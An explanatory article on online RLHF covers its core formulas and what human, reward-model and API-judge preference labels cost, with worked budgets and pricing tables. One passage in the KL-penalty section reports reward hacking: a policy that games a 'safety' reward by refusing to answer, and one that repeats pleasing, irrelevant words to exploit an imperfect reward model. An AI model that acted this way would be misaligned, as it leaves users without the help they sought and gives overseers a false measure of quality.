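# The cost of human, reward-model and GPT-4 feedback in online RLHF, and how query budgets shape the algorithms

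## How online RLHF works and what counts as an interaction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on judgements of its output, for cases where nobody can write down exactly what good output is. It is best known for its use in chat assistants. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it fluent but not very useful in conversation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at this stage. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model continues with George W. Bush, moves on to the governor of Florida, and some lines later mentions an international convention on plant varieties. Developers next fine-tune the model on examples of questions with good answers. RLHF usually follows, and works on qualities that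 people can recognise more easily than they can specify.

Online RLHF learns from comparisons. Someone reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and that choice is a preference label. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual reason for comparing responses instead of scoring them. People find it easier to choose between two responses than to give one an accurate score. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that turns a prompt into a probability distribution over responses. They call whatever supplies the labels the oracle, which means only that the algorithm treats its answers as correct.

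Early RLHF collected its labels before optimising the policy. For InstructGPT, whose method ChatGPT largely followed, OpenAI trained a reward model (a model that gives each response a numerical score) on comparisons covering 33,000 prompts, then optimised the policy against it on 31,000 prompts. Online RLHF instead queries the oracle throughout training, asking for labels on new responses as the policy changes. Labelling costs therefore continue until training ends, and much recent work tries to get the same improvement from fewer labels.

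### One round

Implementations differ in detail, but a round of online RLHF goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from a fixed collection.
2. Sample two or more responses to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Pick two responses per prompt and ask the oracle which is better.
4. Use the labels to update the reward model, the policy, or both.
5. Return to step 1 with the updated policy.

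Online RLHF is simpler than ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an action changes the situation in which the learner must act next. Lambert points out that in RLHF one prompt and one response make up a complete episode, that the response does not determine the next prompt, and that the reward applies to the response as a whole. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats the problem as a "contextual dueling bandit", a standard model from learning theory in which the learner sees a context, chooses two actions and finds out which one is preferred. In this model, each query to the oracle counts as one interaction. Sampling a response does not count, since the learner can generate as many as its hardware allows without querying the oracle.

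### The four formulas

The same two responses can draw different verdicts on different occasions, so the theory treats a label as the toss of a weighted coin. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the weight. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r(x,y)$, and that

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

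The left-hand side is the probability that the oracle prefers $y_1$. It is 50% if the two rewards are equal, 73% if the reward for $y_1$ is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to both doesn't change the probability. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not fully capture human preference but argue that it is a useful approximation.

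Nobody observes $r$ directly. A reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, estimates it from labels. Write $y^+$ for the response the oracle preferred and $y^-$ for the other. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+) - r_\phi(x,y^-)\big).$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the oracle's choice. If the model scores the winner two points above the loser, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the winner two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the parameters change much more.

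The policy should then produce responses with high reward, but not at any price. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe what unrestrained maximisation tends to produce: a policy that maximises a "safety" reward by refusing to answer, or one that repeats pleasing, irrelevant words because an imperfect reward model scores them well. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood when RLHF began:

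$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the trade-off between them. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less room to increase reward.

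Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets from labels to policy without training a separate reward model. The trick is that the objective above has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that expression for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is a normalising constant. It would be hopeless to compute, because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only the difference, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss yields the DPO loss:

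$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The loss falls as the policy $\pi_\theta$ raises the probability of the preferred response, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Pairs that the policy ranks the wrong way round get the largest updates. An online DPO round can need only two responses per prompt, one label and one policy update.

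### Offline, periodic and online

The formulas don't depend on where the responses came from, but RLHF methods differ on this. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) classifies them by which version of the policy generated the responses that the oracle judges. In offline RLHF, the initial policy generates all the responses, and the algorithm fits a reward model and optimises the policy only after all the labels have arrived. Periodic RLHF, which many papers call "iterative", trains a new policy after a set number of batches and uses it to generate the responses for the next set. Online RLHF updates the policy after every batch, and the updated policy generates the next one.

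In the DeepMind experiments, the periodic method collects labels for 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 labels, between one policy and the next. It then retrains both the reward model and the policy from their initial parameters on all the labels gathered so far. Shortening the period improves the results but requires more retraining. The online method avoids this retraining by updating its existing models.

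Dong and colleagues call RLHF "offline" when the algorithm cannot query the oracle any further once training starts. The policy can still generate new responses. The DeepMind offline baseline, for example, samples them throughout optimisation and scores them with a frozen reward model. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) uses "offline" and "online" differently. It places methods on a continuous scale according to $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the copy of the model that writes the responses, with $s = 1$ as fully online. This scale measures how fresh the responses are, so a run can count as fully online without any new labels from the oracle. Online RLHF proper requires both fresh responses and an oracle that labels them during training.

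### Who answers

The oracle in this literature can be a person, a reward model or an API judge. Human feedback came first and gave the method its name. A reward model can replace the person by scoring both responses and preferring the one with the higher score. Dong and colleagues take a similar approach, training a preference model on public datasets because, they say, open-source developers usually cannot afford human labels. An API judge is a general language model, such as GPT-4, that the developer prompts to compare two responses and pays for by the token. Liu and colleagues use an eight-billion-parameter reward model for most of their experiments and GPT-4o-mini, through OpenAI's paid API, for a further test meant to be closer to real human choice.

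In much of the research on saving "human" feedback, no human gives feedback during training. The substitutes also differ in how they label pairs. The eight-billion-parameter reward model is deterministic, so it always gives the same pair the same label. Asghari and colleagues also simulate people with a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, but they draw each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability, so the label can vary when two responses have similar scores.

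The learner often has its own reward model, separate from the oracle and usually much smaller. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, it is built on a network of 0.4 billion parameters. This model can also produce labels. These synthetic labels use no oracle queries, so they do not count against the query budget, the number of labels the algorithm may request. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) report 81,800 oracle queries over three training runs, alongside 99,700 synthetic labels, for *AERO*, an algorithm that sends only some prompts to the oracle. A stated number of training labels can therefore refer to either figure or their sum.

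### Four quantities that go by the name of efficiency

Suppose a batch holds 64 prompts, the policy generates 16 responses to each, and the oracle compares one pair per prompt. The round uses 64 labels and 64 × 16 = 1,024 responses. The 16 responses to each prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the oracle compares one of them.

These are the settings of the DeepMind online algorithm. The learner's reward model scores all 16 responses, including the 14 that the oracle doesn't label, and the policy trains on the highest-scoring against the lowest-scoring as well as on the labelled pair. The full algorithm then samples 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts and trains on those without oracle labels. That brings the round to 2,048 generations for the same 64 labels. Plain online DPO, at two responses per prompt, would generate 128 responses for 64 labels.

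A paper that counts labels and a paper that counts generations can therefore rank the same two methods in opposite orders. GPU-hours, the number of graphics processors multiplied by the hours they run, are another measure, and elapsed time is yet another. Singhal and colleagues report all four, which is unusual. Across three runs with a one-billion-parameter model, online DPO used 192,000 oracle labels, 384,000 generations and about 67 GPU-hours, and each run took about 11 hours. Over the same number of training rounds AERO used 81,800 labels, 3.84 million generations and about 160 GPU-hours, at about 27 hours a run. It needed less than half the labels and was more expensive on every other count. (The two did not end at the same quality, so these figures alone do not settle which is the better buy.)

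GPU-hours and elapsed time also differ, because work can run in parallel and hardware can sit idle. Liu and colleagues divide the time for a training step into generating responses, querying the oracle and learning. They reorganised how processors share these jobs, which cut the time per batch by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with a widely used implementation, without changing the number of labels per batch. In one of their layouts, half the processors are sometimes idle because learning has to wait for new labels and generation has to wait for the updated policy.

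Some papers report only this last kind of saving. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each response against others to the same prompt. Its proposed variant generates responses in just four large stages over 4,096 model updates. This improves hardware throughput and reduces the copying of weights between machines, but these gains don't show how many preference labels a policy needs.

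### Adding up the bill

One formula puts most of this on a common scale:

$$C = p_L L + p_G G + C_{\text{train}} + C_{\text{fixed}}.$$

$L$ is the number of oracle labels and $p_L$ the price of one, which depends heavily on who or what provides it. $G$ is the number of generated responses and $p_G$ the computing cost of a response of average length. $C_{\text{train}}$ covers updates to the policy and to the learner's own reward model. $C_{\text{fixed}}$ is what the developer pays before the first label, such as the cost of writing instructions for labellers or training the reward model that will serve as the oracle. In the 64-prompt round, labels cost more than generation only if one label costs more than 16 responses. With the second, unlabelled batch, the threshold rises to 32.

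Total GPU-hours like those in the AERO comparison already include generation time, so adding $p_G G$ would count it twice. The cost of the processors that run an oracle reward model belongs in $p_L$, and a learner's GPU-hours may omit those processors. Liu and colleagues, for example, ran the learner and the response-writers on eight GPUs and the oracle on a separate sixteen, which served several experiments at once.

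Elapsed time has no separate cost term. It matters when idle processors must be rented or there is a deadline, and it matters most in a fully online loop with human labellers. Collecting 20,000 labels at 64 per round takes about 312 rounds. If labellers took an hour to return each batch, the loop would spend thirteen days waiting for them, even if they charged very little.

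## What a human preference label costs

If a worker earns an hourly wage $w$ and takes $t$ hours to judge a pair, the judgement costs $wt$. Buyers often pay several people to judge the same pair, because people disagree. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) gave the same pairs to four workers and found that the fourth agreed with the majority of the other three about 63% of the time.

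Labs often buy labels through a vendor, which recruits the labellers, checks their work and takes a profit. The lab then throws some of the labels away. Together these give a rough price per usable label:

$$p_L = \frac{k\,w\,t\,(1+m)}{1-d}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of labellers per pair, $m$ is the vendor's markup for checking, management and profit, as a fraction of wages, and $d$ is the fraction of labels the buyer discards.

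If a labeller earns $18 an hour and needs two minutes per comparison, each judgement costs 60 cents in wages. Having three labellers judge each comparison raises the cost to $1.80, and a 50% vendor margin raises it to $2.70. If a fifth of the labels are then discarded, each remaining label costs about $3.38. The margin and discard rate are illustrative. Fixed costs, such as training the labellers, matter most in small purchases. Spending $20,000 on preparation adds $1 per label to a purchase of 20,000 labels, but 10 cents per label to a purchase of 200,000.

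### Published prices

Published prices for a human preference label range from ten cents to more than ten dollars. Bansal and colleagues paid $18 an hour to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For $1,000 they got 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses, or about 17 cents a judgement. At that wage, 17 cents pays for just over half a minute of work. The responses were short, around 50 words each. Four people judged every pair, so a fully labelled pair cost about 67 cents.

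*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) also estimates a cost of 67 cents, but for a single judgement. The estimate is based on Google Cloud's labelling service, which charged about 11 cents per 50 words in 2023, and on an average length of 304 words for a Reddit post with two candidate summaries. It leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates experts charge.

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), from Tencent, puts the cost of a pair of responses labelled by three annotators at ¥6.3, or about 88 US cents, which is 29 cents a judgement. It also puts the cost of a prompt with nine responses at about ¥150. That doesn't match the per-pair price, because nine responses form 36 pairs, which would cost ¥227 at ¥6.3 each.

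In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used fewer than twenty trained annotators instead of crowdworkers. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes to label and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs without pay, so the money spent doesn't reflect all the labelling work.

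The highest and most recent figures come from *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of the RLHF textbook. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

| Source | Year of price | Task | Price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | 2023 | Short chatbot answers | $0.17 | One judgement, at $18 an hour |
| Lee and colleagues | 2023 | Summaries of Reddit posts | $0.67 | One judgement, at a vendor's list price |
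| Li and colleagues | 2024 | Mixed prompts, Chinese and English | ¥6.3 (about $0.88) | One pair, three annotators |
| Liu, Zeng and colleagues | 2025 | Mixed chat, code and maths | $0.10–0.70 | One pair, small trained team |
| Lambert | 2026 | Preference data in general | $1 to over $10 | One preference, or one prompt at the top end |

Much of the spread in cost comes from the length of the text. At Google's 2023 rate, comparing two 400-word answers to a 100-word prompt would cost about $2. Having three annotators compare them would cost about $6, which is well within Lambert's range even without specialists.

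Labellers may also write the prompts. Lambert's *Preference Data*, another chapter of the textbook, shows an early Anthropic interface in which the labeller talks with the model and then chooses between two possible replies. A price for that work includes writing the prompts. The online loop described earlier doesn't need labellers to write prompts because it draws them from a fixed collection.

These differences multiply, so the price of a label can vary more than sixtyfold between two cases that aren't extreme. A label that takes thirty seconds at $18 an hour costs 15 cents with no margin or discards. One that takes five minutes at $60 an hour costs $5, or $9.38 with the same 50% margin and 20% discard rate as before.

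### What experts charge

Specialists can cost far more. In October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys to train AI models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). At that rate, five minutes of a lawyer's time costs about $33 before any vendor margin.

That rate is near the top of a wide range. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median hourly rates that platforms advertise. On 4 December 2026, the medians for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents ran from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. Part of the gap may reflect different jobs, since this broad category would include both bookkeepers and surgeons.

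Generalists now earn much more than the Mechanical Turk workers did in 2023. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 an hour to postgraduate students, or to people with a degree and a few years' experience, to write research questions, answers and evaluation materials. A "Prompt & Response Evaluator" role at the platform micro1, which is closer to preference labelling, is listed at $40 to $70 an hour on AITraining.jobs' *Technical Interviewer, AI Expert* page. The interviewer role, the closest of the three to technical work such as code, pays $50 to $60 an hour. At $55 an hour, a five-minute comparison costs $4.58 in wages alone.

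Advertised rates show what a worker might earn, and the lab's bill will be higher. They also cover a mixture of tasks, so a lab has no reason to pay a lawyer's rate for simple comparisons of chat responses. Some labs don't pay for experts even on difficult pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that people without the relevant expertise often couldn't tell which response was better. Since they weren't paying for expert annotators, they regarded language models with search and other tools as the only practical option for those pairs.

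### Buying by the contract

Although labels can be priced individually, vendors don't usually sell them one at a time whenever a lab's algorithm needs one. Lambert describes a typical arrangement, in which buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions and the vendor then delivers data in weekly batches. A smaller contract might cost about $500,000 and run for six weeks.

The early weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of those batches for poor quality. Discarding half of the labels from the first two weeks, for example, would remove a sixth of the whole order and raise the price of each usable label by 20%. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the team has to keep collecting comparisons of responses from a model it doesn't trust.

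Labelling capacity is also scarce. A buyer who wants labels for maths or code must book them weeks ahead, because vendors schedule workers much as AI labs schedule jobs on computing clusters. The buyer may therefore be unable to delay the work until a better model is ready. Vendors give priority to large orders and well-known customers, and they often discount the first batches, so a new buyer's opening price may not last. Lambert also reports that vendors have repeatedly failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

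At $5 a label, a $500,000 contract buys 100,000 labels, or about 16,700 a week for six weeks. That is enough for about 260 batches of 64 each week. But if the results arrive only once a week, an algorithm designed to update after every batch could learn from new human labels only about six times during the contract.

If a lab has already committed to paying for a full order of labels, an algorithm that needs only half of them saves no money on that contract. The lab saves money only if it orders fewer labels in the next contract, or if it trusted the algorithm enough to place a smaller order initially. Lambert thinks labs probably waste millions of dollars on preference data that never reaches a final model, and treats this as a normal cost of the business.

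Companies with a popular product can collect preference labels more cheaply by showing users two responses and recording which one they pick, as ChatGPT has done, without paying anyone a wage. But in Lambert's example from ChatGPT, the two responses were so close in content that the choice between them meant little. The company also can't require users to read both.

### Twenty thousand labels and two hundred thousand

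Most of the published price range for a human preference label lies between $0.50 and $10. Liu, Zeng and colleagues assume $0.50 per label when they advise others on budgeting. Comparing two 400-word answers costs roughly $2 at Google's 2023 rate, and $10 is near the top of Lambert's range.

| Price per label | 20,000 labels | 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| $2 | $40,000 | $400,000 |
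| $10 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |

An algorithm that trained an equally good policy with a tenth of the labels would save $90,000 at the lowest price and $1.8 million at the highest. Label-saving methods are therefore worth much more to a lab that buys long, carefully checked comparisons than to one with a small team labelling short ones.

Time also limits the cheaper option. At the Skywork team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, 20,000 labels would take seven to ten weeks and 200,000 would take 67 to 100 weeks. A lab that needed the larger set within a few months would have to hire many more people or use a vendor, and would probably pay more per label for the speed.

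### Auctioning the work

An auction might get more value from a fixed budget. In a Vickrey auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them, because their bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) adapts this idea to preference data, but the buyer in its auction pays for responses from language models rather than judgements from people. Four models answer the same prompt, each with a declared quality. The buyer takes the two answers with the highest declared quality and pays for both at the level of the second. The protocol equates quality with length, on the assumption that longer answers tend to be better.

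Zhang and Duan simulated the auction on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, using the dataset's existing GPT-4 scores as the declared qualities. The standard version of the dataset pairs the best response with one of the other three at random, whereas the auction pairs the best with the second best. Zhang and Duan then fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on each version with DPO and had GPT-4o compare the results.

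With a quarter of the data, the model trained on auctioned pairs beat the original model more often than the one trained on standard pairs did, but with more data the model trained on standard pairs did better. Zhang and Duan attribute the reversal to a loss of diversity, since pairs of two good answers contain few examples of bad ones. The auctioned data matched the standard data again under a modified version of DPO that gives more weight to pairs with a larger gap in quality. Each auctioned pair also cost more, since better answers tend to be longer. The cost measure counts only the tokens in the two responses kept, so it omits the judging and the two losing responses.

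Zhang and Duan say honest reporting is each supplier's best strategy, but their payment rule doesn't seem to support this. Someone who overbids in an ordinary Vickrey auction risks paying more than the item is worth. Here the buyer pays the winner, so inflating a claim carries no such risk unless the buyer checks it. The runner-up's own claim even determines how much it is paid. If quality is measured by length, the buyer can check the claim easily, but suppliers then have a reason to pad their answers. The simulation assumes honest reports, so it doesn't test whether suppliers would report honestly.

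An auction for human labels would more naturally be a reverse auction, in which labellers bid the wage they want and the lowest bidders get the work, each paid the lowest rejected bid. The gaps between advertised rates suggest that buyers could gain from this, but they would still need to check whether the cheapest labellers were reading the responses.

### Paying people who have an AI helper

Checking that is harder when labellers use AI themselves. The Skywork annotators could consult search engines and leading language models, and for many factual pairs a model had judged each response correct or incorrect before the annotator saw it. The rules forbade leaving the decision entirely to a model. But a buyer who sees only the finished label can't tell whether the annotator checked the model's answer or just accepted it, and so may pay the price of a human label for a machine's.

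Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse this problem mathematically. Suppose the AI helper is wrong with probability $p$. The labeller chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1, which has a personal cost $c(e)$, and catches an AI error with probability $q(e)$. The final label is then correct with probability

$$1 - p\,\big(1 - q(e)\big).$$

If a helper is right 98% of the time, a labeller who accepts every suggestion is also right 98% of the time, so paying for accuracy gives that labeller little reason to work. Suppose the buyer pays a reward $R$ for each correct label and the helper is wrong with probability $p$. In a simple case, a labeller who puts in effort $e$ catches an error with probability $q(e) = e$, and the effort costs them $c(e) = e^2/2$. Their expected gain from effort is $Rpe - e^2/2$, which is largest at $e = Rp$. To get an effort of 0.8,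 the buyer must set $R = 4$ if the helper is wrong 20% of the time, $R = 40$ at 2%, and $R = 400$ at 0.2%. Full effort costs the labeller only 0.5 in the same units.

Yin and colleagues call this incentive collapse and show that cleverer payment rules based on accuracy don't avoid it. In their model, when payments rise linearly with accuracy, the expected cost of maintaining a given level of human effort grows at least in proportion to $1/p$. Under any rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more correct answers, the cost of careful human labels still grows without limit as the AI helper improves, though the proven lower bound grows much more slowly. The result covers random spot checks, hidden test questions and bonuses for agreeing with other labellers.

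Their remedy is to plant mistakes in a random fraction $\rho$ of tasks, which they call sentinel tasks. On these, the buyer makes the helper give an answer known to be wrong and pays a bonus $b$ to a labeller who corrects it. The labeller can't tell which tasks are sentinels without checking the helper's answer. In the simple case above, the best effort is $e = \rho b$, which doesn't depend on how accurate the helper is. If one task in ten is a sentinel and the bonus is 8, effort is again 0.8, and the expected bonus is 0.64 per task. Getting the same effort by rewarding accuracy costs almost 40 per task when the helper's error rate is 2%. However, the sentinel tasks use up a tenth of the labelling time without producing new labels, and someone has to prepare them.

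In simulations, Yin and colleagues' full method, which also chooses which items to label, cost about 80% less than the alternatives for the same precision on survey data, and about 70% less on protein data. The labellers were formulas that behaved exactly as the model assumes, with a known relationship between effort and accuracy. The tasks were statistical estimates, such as the share of people who approved of a politician's message, rather than preference comparisons.

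Preference labels may be harder to protect with sentinel tasks, because the buyer must know the answer to each sentinel in advance. This is easy when one response contains a false statement or code that doesn't run, but much harder when two sound responses differ in tone or emphasis, because careful labellers can reasonably disagree. A buyer could use only clear cases as sentinels, but labellers who noticed would have no financial reason to think hard about the close ones.

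## What a label from a reward model or an API model costs

If labellers are going to copy an AI model's answers, a buyer may as well query the model directly. For most comparisons, this costs far less than paying a person, and the price depends on how much text the model processes and generates. A reward model on the developer's own hardware is even cheaper to run, but someone has to pay for the labels used to train it.

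### Paying by the token

API providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. The customer pays one rate for input tokens (the instructions, the prompt and both responses) and a higher rate for output tokens, which the model generates. If a label takes $n$ calls, it costs

$$p_L = n\,\big(T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}\big),$$

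where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens per call and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

Lee and colleagues did this sum for GPT-4 in 2023, using the same Reddit summaries whose human labels they priced at 67 cents. Each call had 830 input tokens and produced 61 tokens of written reasoning. GPT-4 then cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. Language models can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt, so each label took two calls, with the order of the responses reversed in one of them:

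$$2 \times (830 \times \$0.00003 + 61 \times \$0.00006) = \$0.057.$$

That is less than a tenth of the human price. The calculation uses GPT-4's rates, although the judge in the experiments was Google's PaLM 2. It also somewhat understates the cost of the experiments' procedure, in which the judge wrote its reasoning in one step, then processed the whole prompt again, with the reasoning added, to produce the verdict. An API customer who copied this procedure exactly would pay for the prompt twice in each ordering, or about 11 cents a label. Asking for the reasoning and the verdict in one reply avoids the extra charge.

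More calls don't necessarily produce a better label. Lee and colleagues also tried sampling 16 rationales for each ordering and averaging the results, but agreement with human labels went down. With a separate call for each rationale, that makes 32 calls, or about 91 cents a label at the 2023 rates.

### Current prices and hidden reasoning

The same label is much cheaper now, at least by list price. In late November 2026, OpenAI listed its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. It still sells September's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, at the September price of $10 and $50. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the range, at $0.10 and $0.50.

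| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Label without hidden reasoning | Label with 1,000 reasoning tokens per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $30 / $60 | $0.057 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.023 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $0.018 | $0.098 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.0045 | $0.025 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | $0.0023 | $0.012 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0002 | $0.0012 |

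The last column matters because current models generate reasoning tokens before they answer. Customers can't see these tokens but pay for them at the output rate, and OpenAI says a call can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Users can turn reasoning off for Luna but not for GPT-6.2 Sol or the two Astra models, so the actual cost of a label from those three is always higher than the cheaper column shows.

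At 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, a GPT-6 Astra label costs 12 cents, which is within the $0.10 to $0.70 that the Skywork team estimated for its human labels. A label from GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, costs just under 10 cents. At about 1,900 reasoning tokens per call it costs 17 cents, the same as Bansal and colleagues paid per human judgement, and at 10,000 it costs 82 cents. The flagship's input price is about a quarter of GPT-4's in 2023, but its output price is only a third lower, and a judge that reasons at length uses mostly output tokens. A label from OpenAI's best model can therefore cost more today than it did in 2023.

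Lambert puts the cost of AI feedback in 2026 at under one cent, with GPT-4o as the example. Feedback from Luna still costs less than that, as does feedback from Terra if it reasons briefly.

Developers can cap the output of each call, but if a model hits the cap while still reasoning, it returns no verdict and they still pay for the tokens. OpenAI recommends initially leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens. With GPT-6.2 Astra, a call that used all of them would cost about a dollar. Web search, which could help on factual pairs, adds a cent per search plus the price of processing the retrieved text.

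Longer responses raise the price of an API label by a smaller proportion than the price of a human label. The post and summaries in the 2023 calculation come to roughly 400 tokens, so about half of the 830 input tokens are fixed-length instructions. Replacing these summaries with two 400-word answers roughly triples the human price, but raises GPT-6.2 Astra's price, excluding hidden reasoning, only from 1.8 cents to about 3.1 cents.

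### Discounts for patience

OpenAI's *Batch API* halves the price of requests that can take up to 24 hours, and accepts up to 50,000 of them in one batch. Several models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, also have a 30% discount for a two-hour window and a 40% discount for an eight-hour one.

These discounts suit periodic RLHF much better than fully online RLHF. Suppose the online loop with 64 labels a round runs on eight GPUs that rent for $3 an hour each. With GPT-6.2 Astra at 1,000 reasoning tokens per call, a round of labels costs $6.28. The two-hour discount saves $1.88 of this, but waiting for the labels could leave the GPUs idle for two hours, which would cost $48. Paying for faster labels isn't obviously worthwhile either, because OpenAI's fast mode doubles the price and would have to save about 16 minutes a round to cover the extra cost.

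DeepMind's periodic method, by contrast, needs 25,600 labels at a time. At two calls per label, that is 51,200 requests, slightly too many for one batch. The half-price batch rate saves about $1,250, while leaving the GPUs idle for a full day would cost $576. Some of the GPUs can also keep working, because the developer can send the first batch while the policy is still generating the remaining responses.

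Caching can also lower the price. When many requests begin with exactly the same text, the provider can store the intermediate results for that text and charge less for reusing them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges 125% of the normal input rate to store the text and 5% each time it is reused. But the shared opening must be at least 1,024 tokens long, and the whole prompt in Lee and colleagues' example has only 830.

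Oddly, it can pay to make the prompt longer. Let $M$ be the minimum length, $N$ the number of requests, $w$ the price of storing text and $r$ the price of reusing it, both as fractions of the normal rate. OpenAI shows that padding a shared opening up to $M$ tokens saves money if its original length is above

$$M\left(r + \frac{w-r}{N}\right).$$

For GPT-6.2 Astra and thousands of requests, this comes to just over 51 tokens. A developer could therefore add about 600 tokens of worked examples to instructions of about 425 tokens and cut the price of a label, excluding hidden reasoning, from 1.8 cents to 1.2 cents. This assumes that every request after the first reuses the stored text, which OpenAI doesn't guarantee. The saving falls to about 6% if each call includes 1,000 reasoning tokens, and the added examples might change the verdicts.

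### How fast the labels arrive

An API judge labels much faster than human annotators. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists limits from 5,000 requests and one million tokens a minute for the lowest paid tier to 15,000 requests and 40 million tokens a minute for the highest. Twenty thousand labels take 40,000 calls, or about 76 million tokens if each call includes 1,000 reasoning tokens. The lowest tier could process them in about 76 minutes, while the Skywork annotators would have needed seven to ten weeks.

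Setting the maximum output higher than needed can slow this down a great deal. OpenAI counts each request against the token limit at its estimated size or its maximum permitted output, whichever is larger. If every call reserves the recommended 25,000 tokens, the same job counts as a billion tokens and takes nearly 17 hours, and each round of 64 labels in an online loop takes more than three minutes.

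Large jobs face other limits. Once traffic reaches a million input tokens a minute, OpenAI advises raising it by no more than 50% every 15 minutes, so a customer in the top tier would need over two hours to reach the maximum rate. The lowest tier can queue only three million input tokens at a time for batch processing with GPT-6 Astra, which is enough for about 1,800 labels, while the periodic method's 25,600 labels need about 42 million tokens.

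### When the provider retires the judge

New projects can no longer plan on using GPT-4, the model behind much of the early work on AI feedback, as a judge. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gave 26 March 2026 as the shutdown date for three older versions. An OpenAI email, which a user reposted on the company's developer forum as *Deprecation notice* (2026), gave 23 October 2026 for the remaining version of GPT-4 and for GPT-4 Turbo. By mid-November, neither model was on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are due to shut down on 14 January 2027.

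The loss matters more for online RLHF than for offline RLHF. An offline experiment needs only its stored labels. For example, Zhang and Duan built their auctioned dataset from GPT-4 scores in a public file, so anyone can still rebuild it. An online experiment generates new responses on every run, so it needs a judge that is still available. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their test with an API judge, so nobody will be able to repeat that test through OpenAI's standard service after 14 January.

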